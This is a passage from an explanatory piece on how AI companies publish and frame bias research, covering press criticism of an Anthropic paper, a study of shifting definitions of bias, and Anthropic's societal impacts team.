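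Companies that publish research on bias can also attract criticism for it. Fox News' *Anthropic's moral compass architect suggested AI overcorrection could address historical injustices* criticizes another 2023 paper, by Amanda Askell of Anthropic and colleagues. They observed that larger models sometimes overcorrect for bias and wrote that this "may be desirable in certain contexts". The article presents this as an argument for intentional discrimination, a much stronger claim than the sentence it quotes. A company's lawyers might well conclude from such coverage that publishing less about bias is safer.

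Strauss and colleagues, whose data run three months past the cut-off date, also think companies are changing what they mean by "bias", increasingly treating it as a matter of a model's personality or values, to deal with before release. They would prefer more research on whether a product in use makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others. Eloundou and colleagues did similar research at OpenAI, so the change was not complete by late 2024.

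Anthropic, at least, kept a team whose work includes this research. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, an article in The Verge, describes the company's societal impacts team. Deep Ganguli, who co-wrote the paper on Claude's decisions, had built up the team over four years. It is small, and it covers elections, persuasion and the effects of AI on the economy as well as discrimination.
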